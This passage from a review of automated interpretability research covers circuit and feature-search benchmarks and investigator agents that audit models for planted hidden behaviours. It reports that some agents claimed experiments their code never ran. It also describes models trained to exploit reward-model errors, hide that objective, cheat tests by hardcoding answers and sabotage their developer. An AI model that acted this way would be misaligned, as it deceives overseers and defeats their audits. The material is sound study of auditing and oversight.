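Khan and colleagues also removed the validation stage and passed HyVE's initial hypothesis straight to the final description. Correct task descriptions fell by 14 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Claude, but by only 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen. Validation therefore helped most for the models whose code usually ran. But Claude's role descriptions still scored 0.51 without validation, compared with 0.58 with it, so an agent can get most of its score on this benchmark without testing its hypotheses.

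On 31 of the circuits, Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, described the task correctly as often as HyVE did when both used the same underlying model. But it intervened on the model being studied in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model.

People who use such agents for real research therefore can't judge the work by its conclusions alone. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has used agents for open-ended experiments and published practical lessons from them in *You and Your Research Agent* (Bissell, Byun and Balsam, 2025). *The Story Is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduced MechEvalAgent, which checks interpretability research against its code and data as well as its write-up. Among other problems, it found that agents reported experiments their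 code did not run.

### Addition in Llama-3-8B

The 84 models are small and unusually tidy, so Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit in Llama-3-8B, a normally trained language model. The circuit adds three numbers and has ten components. Some of them appear important under the logit lens but have little effect when researchers intervene on them. The original paper on this circuit came out after the reported training cutoffs of the models running HyVE, so those models are less likely to have memorised its findings.

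| Model running HyVE | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had written the best descriptions on the small models but did by far the worst here. It often treated a suggestive logit-lens reading as proof that a component contributed to the answer. This may not have hurt its descriptions of the small models much, because every component on the list carried out a step of the program. In a normal model, an agent has to notice when a component that looks important isn't. Ten components from one circuit are too few to rank the models reliably, but the reversal is a reason not to assume that benchmark scores carry over to normally trained models.

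Claude's result is the most encouraging in the study. It correctly described most of a circuit it had probably not seen before, including components that turned out to be redundant. But people had already found the circuit, and they still had to judge which of the three models' descriptions to believe.

### Finding one feature among 131,072

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a concept, such as Portuguese text or job postings, and asks it to find the feature that best represents that concept. This reverses the labelling task, in which the agent explains a given feature. The features come from SAEs for two layers of Gemma 2 9B, and each SAE has 131,072 features. The 20 tasks cover 17 concepts, three of which appear at both layers.

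The agent writes test texts, and a tool returns either the features those texts activate most or how strongly they activate candidate features the agent names. The agent can run any number of tests within an hour before submitting one feature. Tan and colleagues use three scores to compare that feature with a reference feature, which they call the expert baseline.

The rank score measures how prominent the feature is. For each text that expresses the concept, a program ranks all the features in the dictionary by activation. If *r* is the submitted feature's average rank and *r*₀ is the reference's, then

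rank score = 100 × 2*r*₀ / (*r* + *r*₀)

The reference feature scores 100 by construction, because for it *r* equals *r*₀. A more prominent feature can score up to 200.

The activation score measures selectivity. It uses the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen text about the concept activates the feature more than a randomly chosen control text does:

activation score = 100 × max(0, 2 × AUROC − 1)

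Some controls are deliberately confusing, such as English sentences about Portuguese grammar. Perfect separation scores 100 and guessing scores 0.

For the steering score, a program steers Gemma with the feature on 20 unrelated instructions. GPT-4o then rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the concept appears in each answer. If *T* is the average rating,

steering score = 100 × max(0, *T*(feature) − the larger of *T*(no steering) and *T*(random direction)) / 4

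The overall score is the average of all three. These are the results for the reference and five of the ten agents, averaged over three runs:

| | Rank | Activation | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference features | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 | 85.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 65.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 65.41 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 62.93 |
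| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 | 57.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 | 50.27 |

Kimi K3 came first, though its lead over Claude Opus 5 was smaller than the variation between Kimi K3's runs. The agents were nearly as selective as the reference, but even the best agent's steering score was only slightly more than half the reference's.

### How much of the gap is real

The rank score accounts for over 40 per cent of the difference between Kimi K3 and the reference, and it can be very severe. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a feature with an average rank of 642.6, compared with 13 for the reference. The feature was in the top half per cent of the dictionary, but its rank score was only about 4 (100 × 26 / 655.6). Although it separated Portuguese from the controls perfectly and steered slightly better than the reference (88.75 against 85), its overall score was 64, compared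 with 95 for the reference.

The reference isn't a usual human baseline either, because nobody timed experts on the same task with the same tool. Some reference features came from Neuronpedia's public steering settings, and Tan and colleagues selected the others with a procedure that used the benchmark's evaluation texts. The agents had no access to those texts, so the reference had an advantage on selectivity.

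The reference feature also isn't always the best one to steer with. For property listings, two features that agents submitted scored 90 and 94 for steering, while the reference scored 39. But with those features, Gemma's answers were incoherent or badly repetitive 32.5 and 52.5 per cent of the time, which the steering score doesn't directly penalise.

The steering gap of 26 points is harder to dismiss, but the agents had no tool for steering, so they had to predict a feature's effect on output from the texts that activate it. Tan and colleagues describe the result as a lag in causal validation, which the agents had no way to do. The published selection procedure for most of the reference features also relied on activations, so the agents might have closed part of the gap by using the same evidence better. Giving them a steering tool would show how much of the gap came from not having one.

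### Misread measurements

Individual runs are better evidence of what the agents did wrong, though Claude Opus 5 handled the concept "cat" well. One feature scored 32.92 on a sentence about a cat, but the agent also tested it on "Copycat killer", where it scored 44.00, and "Catalytic converter", where it scored 24.54. The agent concluded that the feature detected the letters c-a-t and chose the reference feature instead.

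In the Portuguese run that Tan and colleagues describe in detail, the same model wrote a passage in Portuguese with translations into Spanish and English, which was the right experiment. But it then submitted a feature that had scored higher on the English (4.50) than on the Portuguese (3.81). GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake with clinical symptoms. It tested its candidate on a patient history that mentioned no symptoms, got an activation of 70.25, called this negligible and submitted the feature.

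Running more experiments did not guarantee a better result. Kimi K3 wrote about 39 texts per task and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 83, but Gemini came sixth. Over 60 runs, Claude Opus 5 selected the reference feature 25 times, and in another 27 it measured that feature directly but chose another. Some of those choices may have been reasonable, given the reference's faults. But across the 13 tasks where Tan and colleagues compared the agents' alternatives, Claude Opus 5's had an average steering score of only about 11.

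GPT-4 also misread its own measurements in the FIND tests of 2023. The newer agents make this mistake on much harder problems, so they may still have improved. An agent's experimental record can contain the right answer when its conclusion doesn't, so a person checking the work would need to read both.

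## Agents that audit whole models for hidden behaviour (2025 to 2026)

In an alignment audit, the auditor receives a whole model and has to find out whether training has given the model a goal or habit that its developers didn't intend. The auditor doesn't start with a list of components, as the circuit agents did, or with a concept, as the agents that searched for features did. Researchers can score an audit by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing whether an auditor who knows nothing about it finds it. They call an agent that performs these audits an investigator agent.

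### The blind auditing game

Human researchers tried this kind of audit before AI agents did. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which one group of researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and four other teams tried to discover it.

The objective was to do whatever the model believed reward models rate highly. A reward model is a second network, often used to train a chatbot, that imitates human ratings and scores the chatbot's answers. The scores contain errors, which a chatbot can learn to exploit. The researchers invented 52 such errors, for example that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate in them, even for an omelette. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on machine-written documents that presented all 52 as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The resulting model also exploited errors outside those 47, so it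 had learned something more general than 47 separate habits. At the same time, the researchers trained it never to admit to this objective.

The teams had different levels of access to the model and its training data. After a period of open-ended investigation, each team received one example of the model's odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause. Three of the four teams succeeded by finding the small set of documents about reward-model errors. They could then read the list in those documents or ask the model for it. The fourth team, the only one without access to the training data, failed.

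On the best-performing team, one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder. The researcher gave the model prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until one led to the documents. An ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, found the same documents from the same prompt, so finding them hadn't required interpretability. Anthropic had at first thought the sparse autoencoder might have extracted knowledge that the model was hiding.

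Anthropic also describes an omelette recipe to which the model added chocolate. An auditor who searches the training data for the recipe to find out why only turns up more recipes. But some of the features active while the model writes the recipe are about reward-model errors, and switching those features on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate. Anthropic still concluded that the work didn't settle whether interpretability is valuable for audits in practice.

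### Single runs and pooled runs

In July 2025 Anthropic gave the same game to an investigator agent that could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, which it confirmed by chatting with the model.

A single run won the game 13 per cent of the time. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had an outer agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

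Pooling the agents' findings helps because each agent tends to fixate on its first hypothesis. One that notices the bottled water early may spend the rest of its run on it, while another may start with chocolate in recipes and a third with a strange document about reward models. All three may miss the connection, but an outer agent that reads their reports has a better chance of finding it.

The 13 per cent is the better figure for comparing one model generation with the next, or an agent with a single researcher. The 42 per cent is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether an automated audit would catch a problem before release, because the developer can run as many agents as it can afford. Some of the increase comes from having more attempts. If each run has a 13 per cent chance of success, at least one of four independent runs would succeed 43 per cent of the time, and at least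 one of ten would succeed 75 per cent of the time. If the pooled system used ten or more such runs, at least one agent was finding the answer more often than the outer agent recognised it.

The fairest human comparison is with the three teams that had training data, all of which won. If such teams succeeded only 42 per cent of the time, all three would win about 7 per cent of the time. The people were therefore probably better, though three teams is a very small sample. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, which may have inflated its score. Agents sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways a person wouldn't.

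Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning. This fits the result of the human game, where the team without data lost. But much of the challenge in this game was finding one set of documents, which can be done with either features or search. Auditing a model with no such documents in its training data would be a different problem.

Anthropic also built two behavioural agents. One writes tests for a given behaviour, and it distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88 per cent of runs. The other holds hundreds of conversations with a model, and it found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person then has to review the transcripts.

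### AuditBench

A single game can't show which tools are useful in general, so for *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 subject models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

Each behaviour appears in four models because the researchers combined two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model to conceal it. They planted it with either 3,000 example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing a model that behaves this way. In Sheshadri and colleagues' first published figures, models trained on conversations confessed on about 9 per cent of test prompts before concealment training, and those trained on documents confessed on about 51 per cent. The milder concealment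 method trains the model to imitate answers with the confession edited out. The stronger one, KTO, also penalises the original confessions.

The investigator agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the subject model in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The agent did 16 runs on each subject model in every configuration.

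Some of the tools are black-box, meaning they use only the model's text. Prefilling lets the agent write the first words of the model's answer. User sampling has the model write the user's message instead of the assistant's, and text completion has it continue text outside the chat format. In the scaffolded versions, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them and returns the results. Another tool provides transcripts from Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), which tests a model's behaviour in conversations based on written scenarios.

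| Tool added to chat | Success over all 56 models (%) |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6 |
| None | 35.5 |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

The five white-box tools, which read or change activations, were sparse autoencoder features, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Their effect depended on how the subject model had been trained. On document-trained models with the milder concealment, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On conversation-trained models with the same concealment, the rate stayed at about 34 per cent. On the models with KTO concealment, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

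These differences almost cancel out, so on average the white-box tools made almost no difference. The average is this low partly because it includes steering towards honesty. The other four tools average about 3 points above chat alone.

### Why prompting did best

The scaffolded tools probably did best for two reasons. One is how the researchers planted the behaviours. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own odd behaviour tends to reproduce those documents when asked to continue a text. Scaffolded text completion succeeded 86.6 per cent of the time on document-trained models with milder concealment training and 82.6 per cent on those trained to conceal with KTO. Its overall rate was 58 per cent, which implies an average of about 31 per cent on the conversation-trained models.

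User sampling, in which the model writes the user's messages, can also recover training data. The model that praises Anthropic staff behaves normally with everyone else, so an agent that only chats with it rarely finds the behaviour. User sampling produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies. The agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one, both with milder concealment. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this behaviour.

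The other reason is that scaffolding does work that agents neglect to do themselves. In two thirds of runs, agents given the plain text-completion tool never used it. Agents with the scaffolded version reliably found document-trained behaviours that agents with the plain version found only about 15 per cent of the time. Both versions give the same kind of access to the subject model, so the difference comes from the number and variety of prompts run.

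Neither reason means that text is better evidence than activations. The SAE, logit-lens and oracle tools returned a fixed report on 50 generic prompts, and the agent couldn't ask for another. The scaffolded tools accepted a hint, so the agent could use what it had just learned to direct the next batch. A fairer comparison would let the agent choose which text to read activations on.

### The tool-to-agent gap

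Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator agent. They ran each tool on fixed inputs, gave all the output to Claude Haiku 4.5 in one prompt and asked it for ten guesses at the planted behaviour. In a second test, a model that knew the behaviour judged whether the output contained strong evidence of it. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't help the agent, a difference the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

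Audits can fail because agents don't use a tool or because they rely on it too much. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the subject model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. They were better at finding one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, against 17), but worse at finding a strong concern for animal welfare (37 runs, against 60). Steering models towards honesty often made them claim faults they didn't have, which the agents then investigated.

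Agents can also have the right evidence and still misidentify the hidden behaviour. One subject model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a good clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for this kind of cheating. Another model grows more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. The Petri summaries described exactly this behaviour, but the agents called it sycophancy.

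The second test makes this gap look larger than it would to an investigator who doesn't know the answer, because a clue is much easier to recognise when you do. Part of the gap may also be specific to Haiku 4.5, a small model. Parkhamchuk and Payne used it too, and their agent also neglected its steering tool. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffolding to matter less as agents improve. But the strongest agents of 2026 still misread their own measurements when searching for features, so a better model probably wouldn't close the gap completely.

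### Activation oracles

One way to make activations easier for an agent to use is to translate them into English. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by giving a copy of the subject model extra training. The question contains placeholder tokens, and a program adds an activation from the subject model at each one:

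*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v*/‖*v*‖

Here *v* is the subject model's activation and *h* is the oracle's activation at the placeholder. Dividing *v* by its length and multiplying by the length of *h* gives it the same length as *h*, so activations from different layers reach the oracle at the same strength. The user can then ask the oracle any question, such as "Is this statement true?"

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a model's instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words before or after a passage. They hoped the oracles would learn to read activations in general, and tested this on models with secrets that don't appear in the text the models are processing. In one set of 20, each model gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never says it. The oracle named the word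 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. The best oracles matched or beat the best earlier interpretability method on all four auditing tasks, and matched or beat the best method of any kind on three.

The results inside an agent were much less clear. In AuditBench, oracles were among the strongest white-box tools, but they beat chat alone on only 8 of the 14 behaviours. Their best result was on a model that is sceptical of AI regulation, in its document-trained version with milder concealment. The agent identified this behaviour in 14 of 16 runs with the oracle, 8 with sparse autoencoder features and 1 with chat alone. Even here the agent didn't need the oracle, since it identified the behaviour in 15 runs with scaffolded prefilling and 15 with scaffolded text completion.

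AuditBench used only part of what an oracle can do. Its program asked the oracle one standard question at every token position, whereas Karvonen and colleagues wrote questions for each secret-keeping task and kept the one that worked best. An agent that could write its own questions might do better, but it would also need to know when to distrust the answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that current oracles hallucinate and give vague answers, and that improved training made them more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) adds that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle's failure to mention deception is therefore not good evidence that deception is absent.

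### Better audits without better interpretability

Agents that only read text account for part of the progress in auditing models in real use. Anthropic's conversation agent found behaviours described in the company's Claude 4 report, including a "spiritual bliss" state that the model tends to drift into. Petri used 111 written scenarios to elicit deception and attempts to undermine oversight from 14 leading models. Their success depends on inventing situations and judging transcripts. It shows that AI can do more of an auditor's work, but provides little evidence about whether AI can explain what happens inside a model.

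The case for using interpretability in audits is strongest when a model's behaviour is misleading. Barez and colleagues argue that standard behavioural safety measures are not robust to a model that deceives its developers. The AuditBench models closest to this case are the conversation-trained ones with KTO concealment, where the average success rate across tools was 22.2 per cent. No tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points on these models, and 9 of the 12 did worse than chat alone. The white-box tools helped most on the document-trained models with milder concealment, which were also the easiest to audit by prompting.

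In January 2026 Anthropic published Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues' *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, which tested the company's own audit on easier cases. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic, though the researchers hadn't trained these models to conceal the sabotage. The audit flagged neither of the two harmless models in the test. AuditBench doesn't test for false alarms on harmless models, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. The agent also makes ten guesses, so one that suspected every model of something could score well there but raise false alarms in practice.

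*how good are slop vestigators* compares newer agents with people by grading reports from twelve models against one written by a person. The models had between ten minutes and two hours to investigate, and most of the score depends on how many of the human report's findings they recovered. This is closer to a human baseline than AuditBench offers, although an agent gets little credit for a true finding that the person missed.

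### Planted and natural behaviours

All the success rates above are for planted behaviours, because an audit can be scored only if the right answer is known. Planting can make an audit easier than it would be in real life. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, while a behaviour that emerges from ordinary training may be more diffuse. A natural behaviour also may not come with documents that describe it. The winning teams in Anthropic's game found such documents, and text completion tends to reproduce them.

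But planting a behaviour can also make an audit harder, because a tool can fail when the planting has damaged the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, studied 80 small models trained to follow a hidden rule, such as when to recommend buying a car. The training had damaged the models' ordinary conversation and made their written reasoning easy to tell from the original model's. The researchers then planted the same rules with a gentler method. The more a model's general knowledge and conversation improved, the better the logit lens revealed its rule. In a separate set of 19 models, the correlation between general knowledge and the logit lens's success was 0.76.

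AuditBench itself had a problem of this kind. In its first version, an average of 11.2 per cent of the KTO training pairs contained a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. Some models learned to finish their answers by inventing the user's reply, and the worst did so in 66.3 per cent of its responses to a set of test prompts. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. Three of the retrained models kept about 95 per cent of the original model's ability to follow instructions, so the remaining damage seems modest by that measure.

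These errors don't all point in the same direction, so no simple correction can turn a success rate on planted behaviours into one for natural behaviours. The rankings of tools are also uncertain, because most of the best tool's lead in AuditBench came from one method of planting. Testing on natural cases would help. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies of leading models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels meant for monitoring AI. A developer could give one of its own affected models to an investigator agent that knows nothing about the case, once with interpretability tools and once without, and include a few unaffected models to count false alarms.

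## Whether the results form one series

Audits produce success rates, circuit studies produce grades and neuron studies produce correlations. All of these are numbers between 0 and 1, so they can be plotted on one chart. GPT-4's explanations of neurons averaged 0.15 in 2023. In late 2025, the Delphi pipeline's labels averaged 0.85 on detection in Parkhamchuk and Payne's comparison, *Automating Interpretability with Agents*. A line through those two points would put automated interpretability close to its maximum, but whether the line measures progress depends on what else changed between the two studies.

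### The main results side by side

| Date and study | Explainer | Unit explained | Scoring | Result | Human baseline | Steps automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, Bills and colleagues | GPT-4 | Neurons, GPT-2 XL | Simulation | 0.15 | People scored higher | Examples, first hypothesis |
| 2023, Schwettmann and colleagues | GPT-4 | Artificial functions | Known answers | 52% described adequately | None | Hypotheses, test inputs |
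| 2024, Paulo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | SAE features, Gemma 2 9B | Fuzzing | 0.76 | 0.75 | Examples, first hypothesis |
| 2024, Choi and colleagues | Trained GPT-4o-mini | Neurons, Llama 3.1 8B | Simulation by a trained model | 0.61 | 0.55 | Examples, first hypothesis |
| July 2025, Anthropic | Investigator agent | One whole model | Finding a hidden objective | 13% of single runs | All three teams with training data | Hypotheses, tests, choice of tools |
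| Late 2025, Han and colleagues | GPT-5 | SAE features, three models | Generative accuracy | 0.59 | None | Hypotheses, test inputs |
| Late 2025, Parkhamchuk and Payne | Claude Haiku 4.5 | SAE features, Gemma 2 2B | Average of three scores | 0.82 | 0.68 | Examples, hypotheses, test inputs, steering |
| 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56 whole models | Planted behaviour named in ten guesses | 58% with the best tool | None | Hypotheses, tests |
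| 2026, Haklay and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1 | Components of the IOI circuit | Silhouette score | 0.03 | 0.21 | Hypotheses, interventions |
| 2026, Khan and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Components of 84 small models | Graded role descriptions | 0.59 | None | Hypotheses, interventions |
| 2026, Tan and colleagues | Kimi K3 | One feature among 131,072 | Rank, selectivity and steering | 65.8 out of about 100 | 85.6 (reference features) | Test texts, choice of feature |

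The scoring changes from each row to the next, and the unit changes nearly every time. No two rows have the same combination of subject model, unit and scoring.

The two studies that simulated neurons are the most comparable. Choi and colleagues also tried OpenAI's 2023 prompt format, which pairs each token with its activation, using GPT-4o-mini without fine-tuning as the explainer. This scored lower than their own format but higher than OpenAI's average of 0.151. They note that the two set-ups differed in many ways, including the subject model and the text. So part of the rise since 2023 appears even with the old format, but nobody knows how much of it came from a better explainer.

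Researchers also keep inventing new scores. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three people each read explanations of 50 features and chose which of two texts activated each feature. They chose correctly 87 per cent of the time on average. This is close to Delphi's 85 per cent on detection, but the task was harder because the wrong answer was always a text with a similar meaning. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models wrote descriptions and tested each other's. The score measures how well the testing model's confidence separates activating from non-activating passages, and some of the non-activating ones come from places where a similar feature is active. Both designs have merits, but neither score can be compared directly with the older ones.

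### One label with two scores

Two scores for the same label can be far apart, as an invented feature shows. The feature activates on units of measurement in recipes, such as "grams", always at the same strength. Its label is just "recipes". The test has ten passages of ten tokens each. Five are recipes with one unit of measurement, one is a recipe with none, and four are about something else.

In detection, the scorer classifies all six recipes, and none of the other passages, as activating the feature. Its only error is the recipe with no units, so the label scores 0.9.

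In simulation, the scorer has to predict individual tokens. It knows only that the feature has to do with recipes, so it marks five likely words in each recipe, such as "flour" and "oven". Of these 30 marked tokens, three are among the five that really activate the feature. When all activations are either zero or one fixed value, the correlation simplifies to

score = (*N* × *k* − *A* × *P*) / √( *A*(*N* − *A*) × *P*(*N* − *P*) )

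where *N* is the number of tokens, *A* the number that activate the feature, *P* the number the scorer marked, and *k* the number that are both. Here that is (100 × 3 − 5 × 30) / √(5 × 95 × 30 × 70), or 0.15.

The same label therefore scores 0.15 with one scoring method and 0.9 with the other. This gap is larger than the rise from GPT-4's 0.15 to Delphi's 0.85, so the rise alone is not evidence that explanations improved. They may well have improved, but showing this would require other evidence.

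Even within simulation, the choice of excerpts can change which unit scores highest. *Explainer—AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* summarises an early comparison in which learned features beat every alternative on top excerpts and on random excerpts separately, but not on the two combined, apparently because some directions stay highly active through a whole excerpt. An explanation of such a direction can get a good combined score by separating active excerpts from random ones, without explaining any of the variation within an excerpt.

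### Dividing by the human score

One way to compare results from different tests is to divide the machine's score by a person's score on the same test. A lenient test should raise both scores, so the leniency should cancel out, and sometimes it does. When Choi and colleagues switched to an ordinary simulator, both scores fell by over a third, but the ratio moved only from 1.11 to 1.12.

Across studies the ratio works much less well:

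| Study | Score | Machine | Human | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues, 2023 | Simulation | Lower | Higher | Below 1 |
| Paulo and colleagues, 2024 | Fuzzing | 0.76 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| Choi and colleagues, 2024 | Simulation | 0.61 | 0.55 | 1.11 |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne, 2025 | Average | 81.6 | 67.6 | 1.21 |
| | Detection | 80.9 | 58.0 | 1.39 |
| | Embedding | 87.5 | 85.9 | 1.02 |
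| Tan and colleagues, 2026 | Overall | 65.8 | 85.6 | 0.77 |
| | Selectivity | 92.9 | 98.9 | 0.94 |
| | Steering | 31.5 | 57.8 | 0.54 |

The changes in the table's ratios from year to year are better explained by differences in scoring than by AI overtaking people at interpretability in 2024, pulling further ahead in 2025 and falling well behind in 2026. In the 2025 study, the ratio ranges from 1.02 to 1.39 for the same explanations of the same features. The 1.39 comes from detection scoring, which penalised the experts' careful wording, and the 1.02 comes from embedding scoring. The 2026 ratios range from 0.54 to 0.94, and the lowest is for steering, which the agents had no tool to try.

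The 2023 results don't give a single ratio either. Atkinson and Feucht describe a study from that year by Singh, Hsu and colleagues, who used GPT-3 to explain directions in BERT. A model wrote new text from each explanation, and the score was how much more strongly this text activated the direction than unrelated text did. GPT-3's explanations scored higher than human ones, although the more capable GPT-4 scored lower than humans on a different test that year.

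A ratio also needs a meaningful zero. Guessing scores about 50 per cent in detection, so it is reasonable to count only the points above 50. The agent then has 30.9 points and the experts have 8.0, which raises the ratio from 1.39 to 3.9. Correlations have a similar problem. Squaring them is equally sensible, but it raises Choi and colleagues' ratio from 1.11 to 1.23, which is above the 2025 agent's 1.21.

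The people whose scores form the denominator also changed, from OpenAI's contractors to an expert who could revise for a higher score, and then to experts who wrote for accuracy. Tan and colleagues' baseline isn't human performance. Ratios would be comparable over time only if the same kind of people did the same task under the same scoring, and then the raw scores would be comparable too.

### What made scores go up

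Comparisons within a single study are more useful here, because researchers often changed one thing and kept the rest the same. The numbers below are comparable only within a row.

| What changed | Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer: GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, original prompt (Lee and colleagues) | Simulation | 0.096 | 0.121 |
| Explainer: Llama 8B to Llama 70B (Paulo and colleagues) | Fuzzing | 0.70 | 0.76 |
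| Unit: neurons to SAE features (Paulo and colleagues) | Fuzzing | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Unit: neurons to optimised directions (Bills and colleagues) | Simulation | 0.147 | 0.718 |
| Simulator: ordinary to trained (Choi and colleagues) | Simulation | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Tools: one-shot GPT-5 to GPT-5 agent (Han and colleagues) | Simulation | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Tools: one-shot Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 4.5 agent (Parkhamchuk and Payne) | Average | 83.8 | 81.6 |
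| Runs: one to many, with pooling (Anthropic) | Audit success | 13% | 42% |
| Runs: average to best of three, Grok 4.6 (Tan and colleagues) | Steering | 31.5 | 46.0 |

Changing the unit raised scores the most, although the optimised directions scored well partly because a procedure had fitted them to their explanations. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI also got higher scores by changing the subject model. They trained models with different activation functions (the simple function at the end of each neuron), and GPT-4 explained those models' neurons better. Changing the activation function makes models easier to interpret, which is valuable if developers adopt the change, but it doesn't make the explainer better at interpreting existing models.

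More efficient scoring improves explanations only indirectly, by letting researchers write many descriptions and keep the best, as Choi and colleagues did. They also trained their explainer on good descriptions. An untrained GPT-4o-mini would have needed about 150 attempts to match what the trained explainer achieved with 50. A similar improvement can therefore come from a better explainer or from more attempts.

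Repetition could matter even more for agents. On Tan and colleagues' benchmark, taking the best of Grok 4.6's three runs on each task would raise its steering score by 14.5 points, more than the 10.9-point gap between the best and worst average scores among the ten agents. But 14.5 points is an upper limit, because choosing the best run requires knowing which of the three features steers best, and the agents couldn't measure that.

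The effect of tools is harder to isolate. Han and colleagues used GPT-5 for both of their methods, started both from the same passages, and evaluated both with the same test sentences and activation measurements, so a better explainer can't account for the gain. But their agent used far more computation than a single label requires, and they didn't compare it with the best of several one-shot labels. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's study, a simple script that kept the best of several labels beat the agent.

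### Comparisons that change only the explainer

For forecasting, the explainer's own contribution matters most, because it is the part that might grow with each new generation of models.

In one-shot labelling, using a more capable model has raised scores only slightly. A simpler prompt nearly eliminated GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored no higher than Llama 70B.

Differences between explainer models have been larger when they design their own experiments, both in the FIND tests of 2023 and in the circuit study by Khan and colleagues. But the ranking of explainers in the circuit study wasn't stable. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the best role descriptions on the small models and had the worst results on Llama-3-8B.

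Tan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that general ability carries over. They compared their scores with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of general benchmarks, and report a rank correlation of 0.80. This rests on four models:

| Model | General index | Overall | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 52 | 65.41 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| Grok 4.6 | 51 | 62.93 | 90.11 | 31.47 |
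| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48 | 57.28 | 90.03 | 30.16 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47 | 59.57 | 86.78 | 22.43 |

Four of the 24 possible rankings of four models would give a correlation of at least 0.80, so chance alone would produce a result this good one time in six. The correlation is perfect for selectivity but only 0.40 for both steering and rank. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran in a different software environment from the other three models, which may have affected its score. A straight line fitted to the overall scores rises by about 1.4 points per index point, which would put the reference features some 15 index points above Claude Opus 5. But the four models span only five index points, so this estimate assumes that the line continues for about three times the range it was fitted to.

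The same benchmark includes two successive versions of Claude Opus. Opus 4.8 scored 62.57, with a standard deviation of 5.42 across three runs, and Opus 5 scored 65.41, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The difference of 2.84 points is about half the older model's standard deviation, so it could easily be noise. Opus 5's scores varied less, which would be an advantage in a research assistant, but three runs are too few to be confident that it is more consistent. In the run of the Portuguese task that Tan and colleagues describe, Opus 4.8 scored 69 and Opus 5 scored 14.

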